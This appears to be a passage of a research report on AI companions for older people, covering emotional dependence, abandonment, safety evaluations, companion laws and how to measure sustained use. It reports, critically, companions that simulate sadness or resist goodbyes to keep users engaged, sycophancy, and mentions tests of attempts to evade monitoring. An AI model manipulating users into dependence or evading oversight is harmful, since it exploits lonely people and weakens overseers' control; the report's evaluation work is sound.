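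There is more evidence about adults in general. Earlier research cited by Suh and colleagues found that disrupting an established companion can leave people feeling distressed, rejected or bereaved. *From Reliance to Overreliance* reports that even when a companion remained available, a change in its behaviour could hurt people who had grown used to a particular kind of attention and affection. A widow who has talked to her companion every evening for two years might feel that a new model, even one that makes fewer mistakes, is someone else using her friend's name.

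Physical robots can have a gentler ending. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) reports that some owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, held funerals when the company stopped supporting it. A funeral is an ordinary way to mark a loss and move on, though holding one for a robot may look like a sign of excessive attachment. People also grieve for pets, and their grief is not usually taken as evidence that they should not have had one.

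Zhao and McEwen's own study is about children. In 2021, families with a child aged three to six hosted a robot that helped with reading. Four years later, the researchers interviewed 19 of the families. Eighteen still had the robot, although the children had outgrown its lessons. Some families used it to play music, others kept it as a memento, and some passed it on with a ceremony that resembled a retirement.

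The children had school, siblings and parents, so their experience is weak evidence of how an isolated 85-year-old would cope. But it suggests that people find an ending easier when they choose its timing and can keep something afterwards. A robot that can still play music without its maker's servers makes this possible, whereas a telephone companion leaves nothing to keep when the calls stop.

It is just as unclear how providers prepare older people. Published accounts of New York's programme describe how agencies choose recipients, but not what would happen to them if the state stopped paying. The research trials at least have a planned end, which gives participants some warning. Guingrich and Graziano's participants could also keep using Replika afterwards, an option that people with borrowed robots usually lack.

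If a council had to end a calling service, telling people some weeks ahead and explaining that they had done nothing to cause it would be much better than silence. The council could also ask each of them who else they talk to, and arrange for a person to visit or call anyone who can't name somebody. Reducing the calls gradually might soften the loss or merely prolong it, and no study here tested which. Staff would also need to ring again a month later, because people who say they will be fine may turn out to be struggling.

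If a council collected everyone's wheelchairs because a contract had lapsed, people would blame the council, and few would say the owners should have been less dependent. A provider that encourages an isolated person to rely on an AI companion takes on some of the same responsibility. It can't promise that the product will last for the rest of her life, so it is safest to help her find other company while the companion still works.

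## Do safety tests and laws for AI companions cover dependence and abandonment?

Some safety tests and laws now deal with emotional dependence, but abandonment gets much less attention. OpenAI checks whether its chatbots encourage people to depend on them, and most US states with AI companion laws require companies to guard against dependence in minors. The tests cover what a chatbot says, but not what happens to the user over the following months, so a companion could pass all of them and still be abandoned or replace the user's friends.

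### How OpenAI tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to its report on the model's abilities and risks, introduced a test of "emotional reliance". OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models had handled badly. Other language models graded the tested model's replies and failed any that broke OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 passed 50.7% of the time, and the October version passed 97.6%.

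The improvement is probably real, but it may be smaller than measured. The test was built from older models' failures, so a newer model of equal ability would probably score higher, because it would tend to fail on different questions.

In November 2025, OpenAI made emotional reliance part of the safety review it carries out before releasing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a harder version of the test, which uses simulated users:

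1. A simulated user starts a conversation and tries to draw the model into a bad reply.
2. The model answers, and the simulated user's next message depends on that answer, so the conversation can go in directions that nobody scripted.
3. The evaluation checks every reply against OpenAI's policy, whereas the company's standard tests check only the last one.
4. The score is the share of replies that do not break the policy.

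For example, the simulated user might be a widow who says she no longer answers her sister's calls because the chatbot understands her better. A reply would presumably fail if it agreed that she didn't need her sister, and pass if it comforted her and asked about her sister. The card contains no sample conversations, so outsiders can't tell how OpenAI judges replies that fall between these two.

Newer models do not always do better. GPT-5.4 scored 0.985, GPT-5.5 fell to 0.915, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 0.953. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra improved on Sol. Because the conversations are deliberately difficult, these scores do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

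A score per reply also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Suppose the test consists of 100 conversations with 20 replies each. A score of 0.953 would mean 94 bad replies out of 2,000. There could be one bad reply in each of 94 conversations, or the model could have encouraged dependence in almost every reply of just five conversations. The score would be the same in both cases, though the second would be more worrying for the people involved.

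### Voices and real users

Voice tests matter more for older people because many of the companions made for them speak. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares new voice models with the ones they replaced. It uses two tests, one with recordings from people who agreed to share their conversations and one with artificial speech that OpenAI generated from its safety policies to cover difficult cases. The table shows these results alongside two of the text comparisons. Each row is a different test, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

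| Emotional reliance test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Text, difficult cases (2025) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Text, simulated users (2026) | 0.915 | 0.953 |
| Voice, real recordings (2026) | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Voice, artificial speech (2026) | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The new voice model did much better on artificial speech but slightly worse on real recordings, though the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI suggests that real conversations are often more ambiguous, have longer histories and include users who keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. If that is right, a good score on invented cases is weak evidence that a model is safe for someone who has talked to it every evening for a year.

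Even the test that uses real recordings doesn't follow users over time. It takes a moment from a past conversation and checks how a new model would have replied. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users seem attached in a given week, which would be about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. A weekly figure doesn't show whether those people were attached for only that week or for a year.

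OpenAI also has a separate emotional reliance test for users under 18, with stricter limits than for adults. When a teenager seems to need more support, the company wants the model to encourage contact with parents, teachers or other trusted people. The Astra card describes no equivalent test for older people. Its general rule against encouraging exclusive or dependency-forming relationships applies at every age, but an 85-year-old may need different help from a 35-year-old, since advice to call a friend is of little use to someone whose friends have died.

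In September 2026, OpenAI launched always-on agents called dots, which can follow up with users by text and email. Like ElliQ, they can make contact first, though they are not designed as companions. The appendix on dots covers malicious emails, changes in permission and attempts to evade monitoring. Some of its tests give the model a simulated time budget of up to a year, but none examines whether a user becomes attached over that time. Astra, the model behind dots, did take the ordinary emotional reliance test.

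### Other tests of companion behaviour

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers suicide and self-harm and disordered eating in its mental health evaluations, but has no separate section on emotional dependence. An earlier Anthropic post on users' well-being concentrated on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear). Sycophancy could contribute to dependence, since a companion that always agrees may be easier company than a relative who sometimes disagrees, but tests for sycophancy don't measure whether users become dependent.

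INTIMA, a public benchmark from researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, tests companionship more directly. Its 368 prompts are based on 31 kinds of user behaviour, such as giving the chatbot a name or confiding in it. The benchmark classifies each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. When the researchers published it in 2025, they reported that Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4 all reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. Newer models have since replaced these, so the results are a poor guide to how a companion bought today would reply.

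INTIMA differs slightly from OpenAI's test because it measures whether replies reinforce companionship, which isn't always harmful. A doll that says it is pleased to see its owner, for example, is doing what she wants. The benchmark also doesn't follow users over time, so it can't show which of these replies lead to dependence.

A chatbot could score well on any of these tests by being cold. If it answered every personal disclosure by recommending a helpline, it would never encourage dependence, but lonely people might feel rejected, as some of the older chatbot users in Shi and colleagues' interviews did. OpenAI already checks whether its models refuse harmless requests. A similar check of whether a model still gives comfort in emotional conversations would make a high score on a reliance test more convincing.

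### What the law requires

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the 12 AI companion laws that American states had passed by September 2026. Laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to help.

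The table shows four of the rules most relevant to companions, as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | In force | Main requirements | Protection against dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | Since November 2025 | Notices that the companion isn't human, and a suicide protocol | No specific rule |
| California's SB 243 | Since January 2026 | Notices, safety protocols and annual reports | Reminders to take breaks, for minors |
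| New York's S9051B | From January 2027 | Limits on 12 kinds of companion feature | Minors only |
| Article 5 of the EU's AI Act | Since February 2025 | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of age-related vulnerability | All ages, if significant harm is likely |

New York's 2025 law requires an AI companion to state that it isn't human at the start of every interaction and every three hours after that, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, and Mondaq reports that penalties can reach $15,000 a day. The law's requirements are the same for older and younger users.

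California's law goes further by requiring companies to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, as Levi, McTigue and Slawe (2025) explain in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*. The first reports, due in July 2027, will include how often a chatbot referred someone to a crisis service and the procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. They will not show how many users had trouble limiting their use or how many stopped using the chatbot. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* adds that California, unlike New York, lets individuals sue. An older person injured by a violation could therefore sue the company without waiting for the state to act.

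SB 243 was also the first of these laws with protections designed for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Tobey and colleagues found that every state in their comparison except New York and Rhode Island imposed extra duties when the user was a minor. These duties generally include taking reasonable steps to prevent emotional manipulation and dependency, and to stop companions from using points or rewards to prolong use. A company in one of these states may therefore have to guard against dependence in minors but not in older adults.

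Some provisions could still help her. Several states extend their crisis procedures beyond suicide, for example to severe emotional crises. Oregon requires companies to use clinical expertise to decide how the AI should respond when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information. Washington bars AI companions from claiming to be human to users of any age.

### A sad robot and an age check

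New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026, shows the difference in protection most clearly. In the commentary *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, Brinsa (2026) says the law restricts simulated emotions, flattery and the use of something a child confided the day before. The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, which makes the users feel guilty and keeps them talking.

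Hyodol's early script, in which the doll says it has waited all day for its owner, relies on much the same emotion. A chatbot in New York that used a script like that with a 12-year-old could break the new law, which doesn't restrict using it with an 84-year-old. Legislators may reasonably think adults can judge these scripts for themselves, but that is less convincing for someone with dementia, who may believe the doll really was waiting.

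The law could also affect older people through age checks. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that companies must either remove the restricted features for users in New York or establish that the user is an adult. According to Brinsa, every user gets the child's version until then. Someone who struggles with a Wi-Fi password may also struggle with an age check. If she doesn't complete it, her companion could stop mentioning what she told it yesterday, and she may give up on it without knowing why. A provider that supplies companions to older people could avoid this by completing the check during set-up.

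### Federal, European and Chinese rules

Federal action in the United States has also focused on children. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor their companion chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The GUARD Act, introduced in the Senate the following month, proposed banning AI companions for minors.

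Think Global Health reports that Senator Mark Kelly wrote to the Senate's Special Committee on Aging, urging Congress to examine how chatbots and companions affect older adults and to introduce stronger safeguards. Most of the article is about criminals who use AI to defraud older people, and the state measures it describes deal with disclosure, privacy and scams. Preventing fraud would not necessarily prevent dependence, because people can also become dependent on an honest companion.

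The article also describes a romance scam victim who knew that the chatbot sending the messages didn't love them, but valued hearing from it in the morning. "My children won't even call me once a month," the victim said. This person would have learned nothing new from a notice every three hours that the chatbot wasn't human. Disclosure prevents deception, but people can still become dependent on a chatbot they know isn't human.

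The European Union's AI Act comes closest to protecting older people by name. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if they distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans manipulative techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead to the same kind of harm. Both bans cover older people as well as children.

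But the threshold of significant harm is high. A companion might well reach it by telling a lonely man that his daughter was after his money and persuading him to stop seeing her. Keeping him talking for an extra hour every evening probably would not be enough, even if he gradually saw less of his daughter as a result. Article 5 also doesn't require companies to measure dependence, so a regulator would have to find the evidence some other way.

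China regulates emotional dependence on AI directly. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026), a Beijing Review article, begins with Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years. A December 2025 draft of the rules had a section on older users that required providers to help them name an emergency contact and barred companions from imitating their relatives. The draft also required providers to give notice before withdrawing a service. Of the rules discussed here, it came closest to addressing the loss of a companion.

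### Does anyone have to report abandonment?

None of the main requirements that Tobey and colleagues identify in the 12 state laws concerns user retention, why people stop using a companion, or the closure of a service. A company could comply with the rules on disclosure and suicide and still lose 90% of its users within a month or shut down overnight.

Medical regulators never review many AI companions as medical devices, even though many companions for older people remind them about medicine or claim to relieve loneliness. Think Global Health reports that companies such as Character.AI and Replika avoid this classification by presenting their products as lifestyle or companionship aids. The research organisation Data & Society told the Food and Drug Administration that this wellness label no longer matches the risks. The label may also keep companions away from health-technology assessors,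 the bodies that advise health services on whether a treatment or device is worth paying for.

Public purchasers have more power to get this information than anyone else because they can make it a condition of payment. New York may already privately receive the number of ElliQ robots returned, but its published results omit it. If so, publishing the number would take little effort and would help other states decide whether to buy the robots.

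A contract could require the supplier to report how many people still use the companion after six and 12 months and why the others stopped, with deaths counted separately. It could also require several weeks' notice before the service closes, a way for users to keep their photographs and messages, and a list of those who rely on it for medication or emergencies. A supplier that can calculate 37 interactions a day for each user can also count how many people have stopped, although a small company might object to the extra work.

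### Is dependence a safety problem?

The main argument for treating dependence as a safety problem is that exchanges that are harmless on their own can add up to harm. Suppose a companion tells a widow every evening that it enjoyed their conversation. No reply is false or cruel, and each would probably pass OpenAI's test. If she has stopped phoning her sister a year later, no single evening will explain it. Noise at work can cause harm in a similar way. An hour beside a loud machine may do no lasting damage, but years can make someone deaf, so safety rules limit exposure over time as well as sudden loud bangs.

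Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI users offers some evidence that these relationships change slowly. Among the 331 people still using chatbots after a year, the number who described their use in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. A one-conversation test could not detect such a change. However, most of the users were young.

Critics can reply that adults are entitled to choose their own company. Sara Megan Kay, who calls a Replika companion her husband, told Axios that people like her know what they are getting into: "We're lonely, not stupid." A regulator that treated every attachment as harmful would be patronising and might take away something that makes a hard life better.

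Kay's point is a good reason not to ban companions for adults, but a weaker reason not to measure dependence. People also choose to drink, and researchers still record how many can't stop. Kimberly Russell, a lawyer who specialises in harm from AI, told Axios that adults as well as children are becoming dependent on these products and isolated from real support. Her work gives her an interest in finding such cases, and she didn't estimate how common they are. Without measurements, neither she nor the companies can show how many people are affected.

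The law may come to cover dependence anyway. Axios reports that in lawsuits Character.AI settled in January 2026, courts treated the chatbot as a product, not as protected speech. If other courts agree, a person harmed by dependence could argue that a companion's design was defective. The families who sued had children who had died or been injured, so it is unclear how a court would treat an older person whose friendships had slowly faded.

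### When abandonment is dangerous

Abandonment seems more like a matter of product quality than safety. If someone finds a talking robot boring and puts it in a cupboard, the county that paid for it has wasted money, but the person is no worse off. Many people stop using a companion for good reasons, and some stop because it was harming them. Treating all abandonment as a safety failure could be dangerous, because it would give companies an excuse to make their products harder to leave. The apps in De Freitas and colleagues' study that tried to keep users from saying goodbye would score better on a measure that rewarded retention.

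This is right about most abandonment, but not when other people rely on the companion. Suppose a man phones his mother every morning until the council gives her a companion that checks on her daily and alerts a social worker if something is wrong. He then starts phoning only on Sundays. She later gets tired of the companion's questions and unplugs it, but tells nobody because she doesn't want to seem ungrateful. If she then falls on a Monday, her son may not find out until the following Sunday, whereas he would have known by Tuesday morning if he still phoned every day.

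She is less safe than if she had never had the companion, because it replaced a check that worked, and nobody noticed when the companion stopped. Similarly, a woman who has thrown away her paper chart because a robot reminds her to take her ten medicines could miss doses when she stops using the robot. Talking Buddy could not have raised the alarm for Chung Yun-hee if she had stopped answering its calls and nobody had followed up.

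Somebody has to notice that the mother has stopped using the companion and find out whether anyone was depending on it to keep her safe. It makes little practical difference whether we call the problem "abandonment" or a failure of the check-in service. The second description has some merit, since she was free to unplug the companion and the danger came from her son not knowing.

AI companions that handle medication, falls or daily check-ins should alert someone when they stop, as a smoke alarm beeps until someone replaces its dying battery. When such a companion goes silent, the provider should contact the user or someone the user has chosen, and ask what the companion was doing for the user and who will do it now. Users should also be able to say that they don't want it back. Companions used only for conversation can go silent without an alert, although a person who loses one may still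 need support.

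## How could sustained use be measured so that it is informative?

Evaluators could learn much more from sustained use if they checked it at fixed times after people start, included everyone who started, and measured how those people were doing at each check. Barak Ventura and colleagues suggest something similar for technology that helps people who are blind or have low vision. They would record who is still using a device after 30, 90 and 365 days. They would also record how well and how quickly people complete tasks with it, how often it makes errors or causes safety problems, how long training takes, how satisfied users are, and whether their quality of life or independence changes.

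Nobody has yet tested this list of examples as a procedure, and some of them need adapting for companions. Task completion can be measured when someone reads a label, but not when they chat about the Grand Canyon. A county could instead measure loneliness, time with other people and signs of emotional dependence. It would need to start before the companion arrives to have a baseline.

Checking use at 30 days, 90 days and one year would pick up different problems. Someone who has stopped by day 30 may never have got the Wi-Fi working. By day 90 much of the novelty has probably worn off, as it had after two months for owners of the Karotz rabbit. A one-year check allows time for illness, bereavement and contract renewals, though it would still miss the later peak in abandonment that Phillips and Zhao found after five years.

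Germany already requires makers of prescription health apps to report use and outcomes together. Since 1 February 2026, they have had to supply data on how patients benefit from the apps in everyday use, according to Covington's *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026). According to digiDEM Bayern, a Bavarian dementia research project, the data cover how much people use an app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their own health, and the results are meant to affect the price that insurers pay. Under a draft of the rules from the Bundesgesundheitsministerium, the German health ministry, a federal regulator will publish the results. The rules show that a public payer can ask for this information, although these apps are not companions and it is too early to tell whether the rules improve anything.

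### Reading a retention curve

Retention on a given day is a fraction:

R(t) = N(t) / N(0)

N(0) is the number of people who started using the companion, and N(t) is the number still using it t days later. R(t) is N(t) divided by N(0), and a graph of R(t) over time is called a retention curve. The curve starts at 100% and falls as people stop using the companion.

The evaluator has to decide beforehand what "still using" means. One reasonable rule would be to count anyone who has used the device in the previous 14 days, and to phone anyone who seems to have stopped. The call is needed because a period with no logged use can mean that a reminder worked, as Zubatiy and colleagues point out.

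The shape of the retention curve is informative, as well as its end point. Suppose two counties each give AI companions to 200 people, and each has 90 users left after a year.

| Invented companion | Users at 30 days | Users at 90 days | Users at 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady losses | 187 (94%) | 164 (82%) | 90 (45%) |
| Early losses | 110 (55%) | 95 (48%) | 90 (45%) |

In the first county, about 0.22% of the remaining users stop each day, so the fraction still using the companion after t days is R(t) = (1 − 0.0022)^t. In the second, almost half the recipients stop within a month and hardly anyone stops after that. The second county should probably look at how it chooses recipients and sets up the companion. In the first, users may be stopping gradually because the conversation is repetitive or their health is declining, and a 30-day trial would have been too short to show the problem.

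*The Law of Attrition* (Eysenbach, 2005) suggests summarising such curves by their "usage half-life", the time it takes for half the users to stop. The half-life is a little over ten months in the first county and less than three in the second. The paper also describes a third shape, in which curiosity keeps nearly everyone using the product for a while, then use drops sharply and levels off at a stable group of committed users. A companion with that curve would have excellent usage figures until the curiosity wore off.

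Some products never reach a stable group of users. Eysenbach gives the example of a website on which 58 heart patients could record their condition and message their clinicians. Twenty-six used it over three months, 16 were still using it after a year, eight after two years and four after three years. The one-year figure of 28% would have been a poor guide to the 7% who remained two years later.

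Retention also depends on how hard researchers try to keep participants involved. In a trial of MoodGYM, an online programme for depression, 22.5% of participants completed all five modules, compared with 0.5% of people who found the programme on the internet. Trial participants may have been more motivated to begin with, but Eysenbach attributes part of the difference to research assistants contacting them. A county that wants to know whether people will keep using its companions under ordinary conditions should therefore avoid weekly visits from researchers, or at least report them.

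### Counting the ways of stopping

A retention curve combines everyone who has stopped. To separate them, an evaluator can draw a curve for each reason, showing the share of all recipients who have stopped for that reason by day t:

C(reason, t) = number who stopped for that reason by day t / N(0)

If the evaluator knows what happened to everyone, R(t) and these shares add up to 100% on any day. Statisticians call each share a cumulative incidence, and they call the reasons "competing risks" because one can prevent another, as when a user dies before she could get bored with her robot.

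Surgeons have the same problem when they track how long artificial hips last. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* (Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of five patients. One dies after three years, another needs a repeat operation after five, a third dies after seven, and two are alive with their original implants after ten. One of the five implants failed, so the cumulative incidence of failure is 20%. The Kaplan–Meier method, a common alternative, removes the first patient from the calculation when she dies. That leaves four patients when the implant fails, so the method gives a failure rate of 25%. It assumes that the first patient would have had the same chance of a repeat operation as the patients still alive.

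The choice between the two methods matters more as deaths accumulate. Among 84,843 hip replacements in a Danish register, they gave failure rates of 4.3% and 4.1% after five years, and 8.5% and 7.2% after ten. The gap could be wider for AI companions if many users are in their eighties and others stop because they have moved or recovered.

Ranstam and colleagues see a use for both methods. A patient considering surgery wants to know how long the hip will last if she lives, while a health service needs to know how many repeat operations it will have to pay for. Similarly, a daughter might ask how likely her mother, if she stays well, is to tire of a companion, while a county needs to know how many of its robots will end up unused.

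Deaths and moves should also be recorded separately, because someone who has moved can still explain why the companion didn't go with her. Recovery needs its own category too, so that stopping for that reason isn't counted as a failure.

A single cumulative incidence is easy to misread. If 25% of recipients have stopped in disappointment, the other 75% includes people to whom something else happened first, as well as any who are still using the companion. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* makes this point in general terms.

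### Leaving the study without leaving the companion

Measures of sustained use are not informative if evaluators mistake study dropout for abandonment. Eysenbach separates the two but expects them to occur together, because people who lose interest in a product also lose interest in questionnaires about it. That probably happened at the Brazilian hearing-aid clinic, where almost half the people selected for follow-up did not take part.

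The Character.AI study is a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their 1,182 participants before the second survey, but about 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them, and could no longer be contacted. About nine in ten of the roughly 480 people the researchers could still reach seem to have replied.

Of the 439 people who replied, 331 (75%) were still using chatbots. Overall retention would be 28% if all 743 people who didn't reply had stopped, and 91% if they had all continued. It might be above 75%, because heavy users were overrepresented among those who didn't reply, and the heavy users who did reply were more likely than lighter users to have kept using chatbots.

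Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction to adjust their other results for dropout. They first used information from the original survey to estimate each person's chance of returning. The strongest predictor was the number of tasks the person had successfully completed on Prolific, which presumably has little to do with how chatbots affect anyone. They then gave each participant a score, which was higher for people who had returned despite a low estimated chance of doing so, and included it in the analysis of well-being. If those people differed from the rest in ways the survey hadn't measured, the score could account for some of the difference.

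The correction can't recover the missing answers. If a man stopped doing surveys because he was spending his evenings with his chatbot, his answers from a year earlier might not reveal it. A county with 200 robots could more simply telephone people, and ask a relative or neighbour when nobody answers.

The paper also describes the 108 former users in one place as having given up Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots at all. Someone who had moved to a rival app would fit only the first description, so a questionnaire should ask about both.

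### What happened to 200 recipients

Suppose a county gives a companion to 200 lonely older people and finds out what happened to every one of them after a year.

| After one year | People | Share of recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Still using it | 90 | 45% |
| Stopped in disappointment | 50 | 25% |
| Stopped because the need had passed | 20 | 10% |
| Died or moved into care | 15 | 7.5% |
| Lost it to a fault or a cancelled contract | 25 | 12.5% |

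A real record would need more rows, such as ones for people who replaced the companion with something better or could no longer hear it. If the county left out the 60 people in the last three rows, the share who stopped in disappointment would rise from 25% (50 of 200) to 36% (50 of 140).

The county gave out 200 companions. Ninety people still use theirs, and 60 of them are less lonely than they were at the start. The supplier could truthfully advertise that 67% of users are less lonely, but those 60 are only 30% of the people who received a companion. The 30% figure counts everyone who stopped as a failure, including a widow who made friends at a choir and no longer wanted the robot. If the county counts the 20 people whose need had passed as helped, the total is 80, or 40%.

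The 40% figure is fairer to people who recovered, but using it assumes that the companion contributed to their recovery. The 25 people who lost the companion count against the programme, which failed to keep their companions working. But some of them may have been doing well until then, so their loss is poor evidence that people disliked the product.

*The Results Are In*, a page by ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, gives a figure of the first kind: the robot reportedly reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents. The respondents were only about 60% of the people the company approached, and an unknown share of everyone who had received a robot. The page appears to describe the survey that Broadbent and colleagues published, in which 80% of respondents felt less lonely with the robot. The company may have counted weaker answers as favourable, but it should explain the difference on its page.

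Now suppose that 18 of the county's 90 current users (20% of users and 9% of recipients) show harmful dependence, such as having tried and failed to cut down or having given up seeing friends. The number of people who are less lonely without being harmfully dependent could be anywhere from 42 (21% of recipients), if all 18 are among the 60 who are less lonely, to 60 (30%), if none are. To find the actual number, the county needs to look at both results for each person, since someone can be less lonely and still be unable to stop.

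### Would they have improved anyway?

Even a complete record of 200 people can't show how the companion affected them. When a county selects people because they are lonely, as in New York, it can expect some of them to become less lonely with or without a companion, an effect called regression to the mean.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* reports a four-week trial in and around Tokyo that shows how a comparison group helps. Researchers randomly assigned 73 lonely people who lived alone, with an average age of 82, to receive a talking robot immediately or to wait for one. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 without it, so the robot's estimated effect was 3.1 points, with a wide plausible range of 0.4 to 5.9. The result is also a poor guide to the effects of AI companions, because human operators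 wrote the robot's personal replies around the clock, and some of the benefit may have come from contact with a person.

In a later analysis of the same trial, people who started out lonelier improved more. *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* warns against concluding from this that services should give robots to the loneliest people first, because regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. The analysis pooled everyone's weeks with the robot and had no robot-free group for comparison.

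If 400 people qualify and the invented county can afford only 200 companions, it could choose fairly by lottery and use the 200 who miss out as a comparison group. It must follow everyone in both groups for the year, including those who give the companion up. Suppose 80 people (40%) in the companion group are less lonely after the year, compared with 70 (35%) in the other group. The companion would then account for only about ten of the 80, and with groups of this size, a gap of five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

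Leaving out people who stopped would bias the comparison, because the lottery makes the two groups alike only if everyone assigned to them is counted. Guingrich and Graziano analysed only the 155 people who completed their Replika trial, of the 183 who began. The chatbot group lost 12 people and the word-game group lost 16, so the bias was probably small, but it could be much larger in a year-long study of people in their eighties.

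The county also has to decide what to offer people who don't win the lottery. The Tokyo researchers gave their control group the robot after four weeks, which is fair and encourages people to stay in the study. But the comparison ends at that point, so this design can't detect a dependence that takes a year to develop. Elizabeth Broadbent suggested to The Robot Report that a trial of ElliQ could have "half with ElliQ and half with something else". For lonely people, the alternative could be a weekly call from a volunteer. That comparison would be more useful, since a county with money to spend on loneliness could pay for either.

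### Telling benefit from habit

People can keep doing something that does them no measurable good. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 22% of respondents from the chatbot group had kept using Replika, while 62% of respondents from the word-game group had kept playing. Judged by retention, the games were nearly three times as successful, but neither activity had reduced loneliness more than the other.

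The same trial shows why evaluators should measure use after any rewards have ended. During the three weeks, people in the chatbot group used Replika an average of 6.6 days a week, but they were earning bonuses of up to $10 a week for doing so.

A planned pause offers a more direct test. In Eysenbach's version, a "run-in and withdrawal" design, researchers first let people use a product until those who don't want it have stopped, then randomly choose half of the remaining users to go without it. The invented county could ask 45 of its 90 users to pause for two weeks while the other 45 carried on. If the people who paused became lonelier and stayed that way, the companion was probably helping them. If they were restless for a few days and then felt as well as before, habit would better explain their use. If they began seeing more of their friends, the companion may have been displacing time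 with them.

The results would apply only to people who had kept the companion for a year. Eysenbach also warns that the design works only if the benefits fade when use stops. If a companion had taught someone to manage anxious nights, she might sleep well throughout the pause, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it had never helped.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such a pause in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Software in each person's browser blocked 36 AI sites and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices.

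Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. This effect is small, but the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the pause ended. The 14-day group also saw people in person more often. Some said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot, though 42% of the comments from this group reported little or no change in their social lives. The pause had no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader measures of well-being.

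The participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the results can't be applied directly to a widow who talks to ElliQ every evening. An office worker who loses an assistant may be able to ask a colleague instead, but the widow may have nobody to turn to. The study also included only people who would accept $40 a week to stop using AI, which probably excluded those who felt they couldn't do without it. A study of companions should count the people who refuse to pause and ask them why, since their reasons may be its best evidence of dependence.

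Even a well-run pause can lose more participants from one group than from another. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. This may be because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, while the one-day group could earn less than $6. Among those who completed the survey, 81% of the 14-day group had fully complied, compared with 92% of the one-day group.

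Older users would need more protection during a pause. Medication reminders and emergency alerts should stay on, someone should phone during the first few days, and anyone should be able to end the pause without giving a reason. The two-month break in *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* suggests that a pause is feasible for older users, but all five women took the break, so there was no comparison group.

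An interview soon after someone stops using a companion is cheaper than either design and can provide explanations that they can't. A caseworker could call within two weeks of the last use and ask what happened, what the person does with that time now, and whether they would like the companion back. A brief entry on a form is not enough to explain why someone stopped. The Tokyo researchers recorded why six people left their trial, but for all except one, who had a hearing problem, the published reason is only that they declined to take part. Those five might have been bored, ill or annoyed by the robot.

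### Should anyone set a retention target?

A retention target would reward companies for making products that are hard to leave, as some companion apps already are. Eysenbach suggests that more people stop using a product when stopping is easier, so a supplier could improve its retention figures by hiding the off switch.

A well-intentioned feature could produce similar behaviour. Barak Ventura and colleagues suggest that AI could monitor device use and offer personal support to keep people engaged. That makes sense when a blind man has stopped using a navigation app because nobody showed him how it works. In an AI companion, the same feature might pester a woman who uses it less because she has begun to spend her afternoons with a neighbour.

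This is a convincing reason not to pay suppliers by retention, but a much weaker reason not to record retention. A county could instead pay for complete follow-up, so that the supplier earns the same whether a user stays or leaves, as long as it finds out what happened to her. The county could also test how the companion responds when a user says goodbye, and time how long it takes to cancel. Germany's scheme will be worth watching because it ties an app's price to results that include how much people use it. If use counts for too much, app makers will have a reason to prolong use.

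Another objection is that a year is too long, because the product will have changed several times before the results arrive. Zhang and colleagues could not see what Character.AI had changed during their study, so they could not tell whether updates had affected their participants. Evaluators can partly address this by recording the date of each update and enrolling new users every month. If use drops in June among both new and long-standing users, an update is the likely cause. If each monthly group's use drops in its own third month, it is more likely that the novelty wore off. The 30-day and 90-day figures will also arrive soon enough to be useful for a new version. The one-year figure measures use of the whole service, including its updates, as older people experience it.

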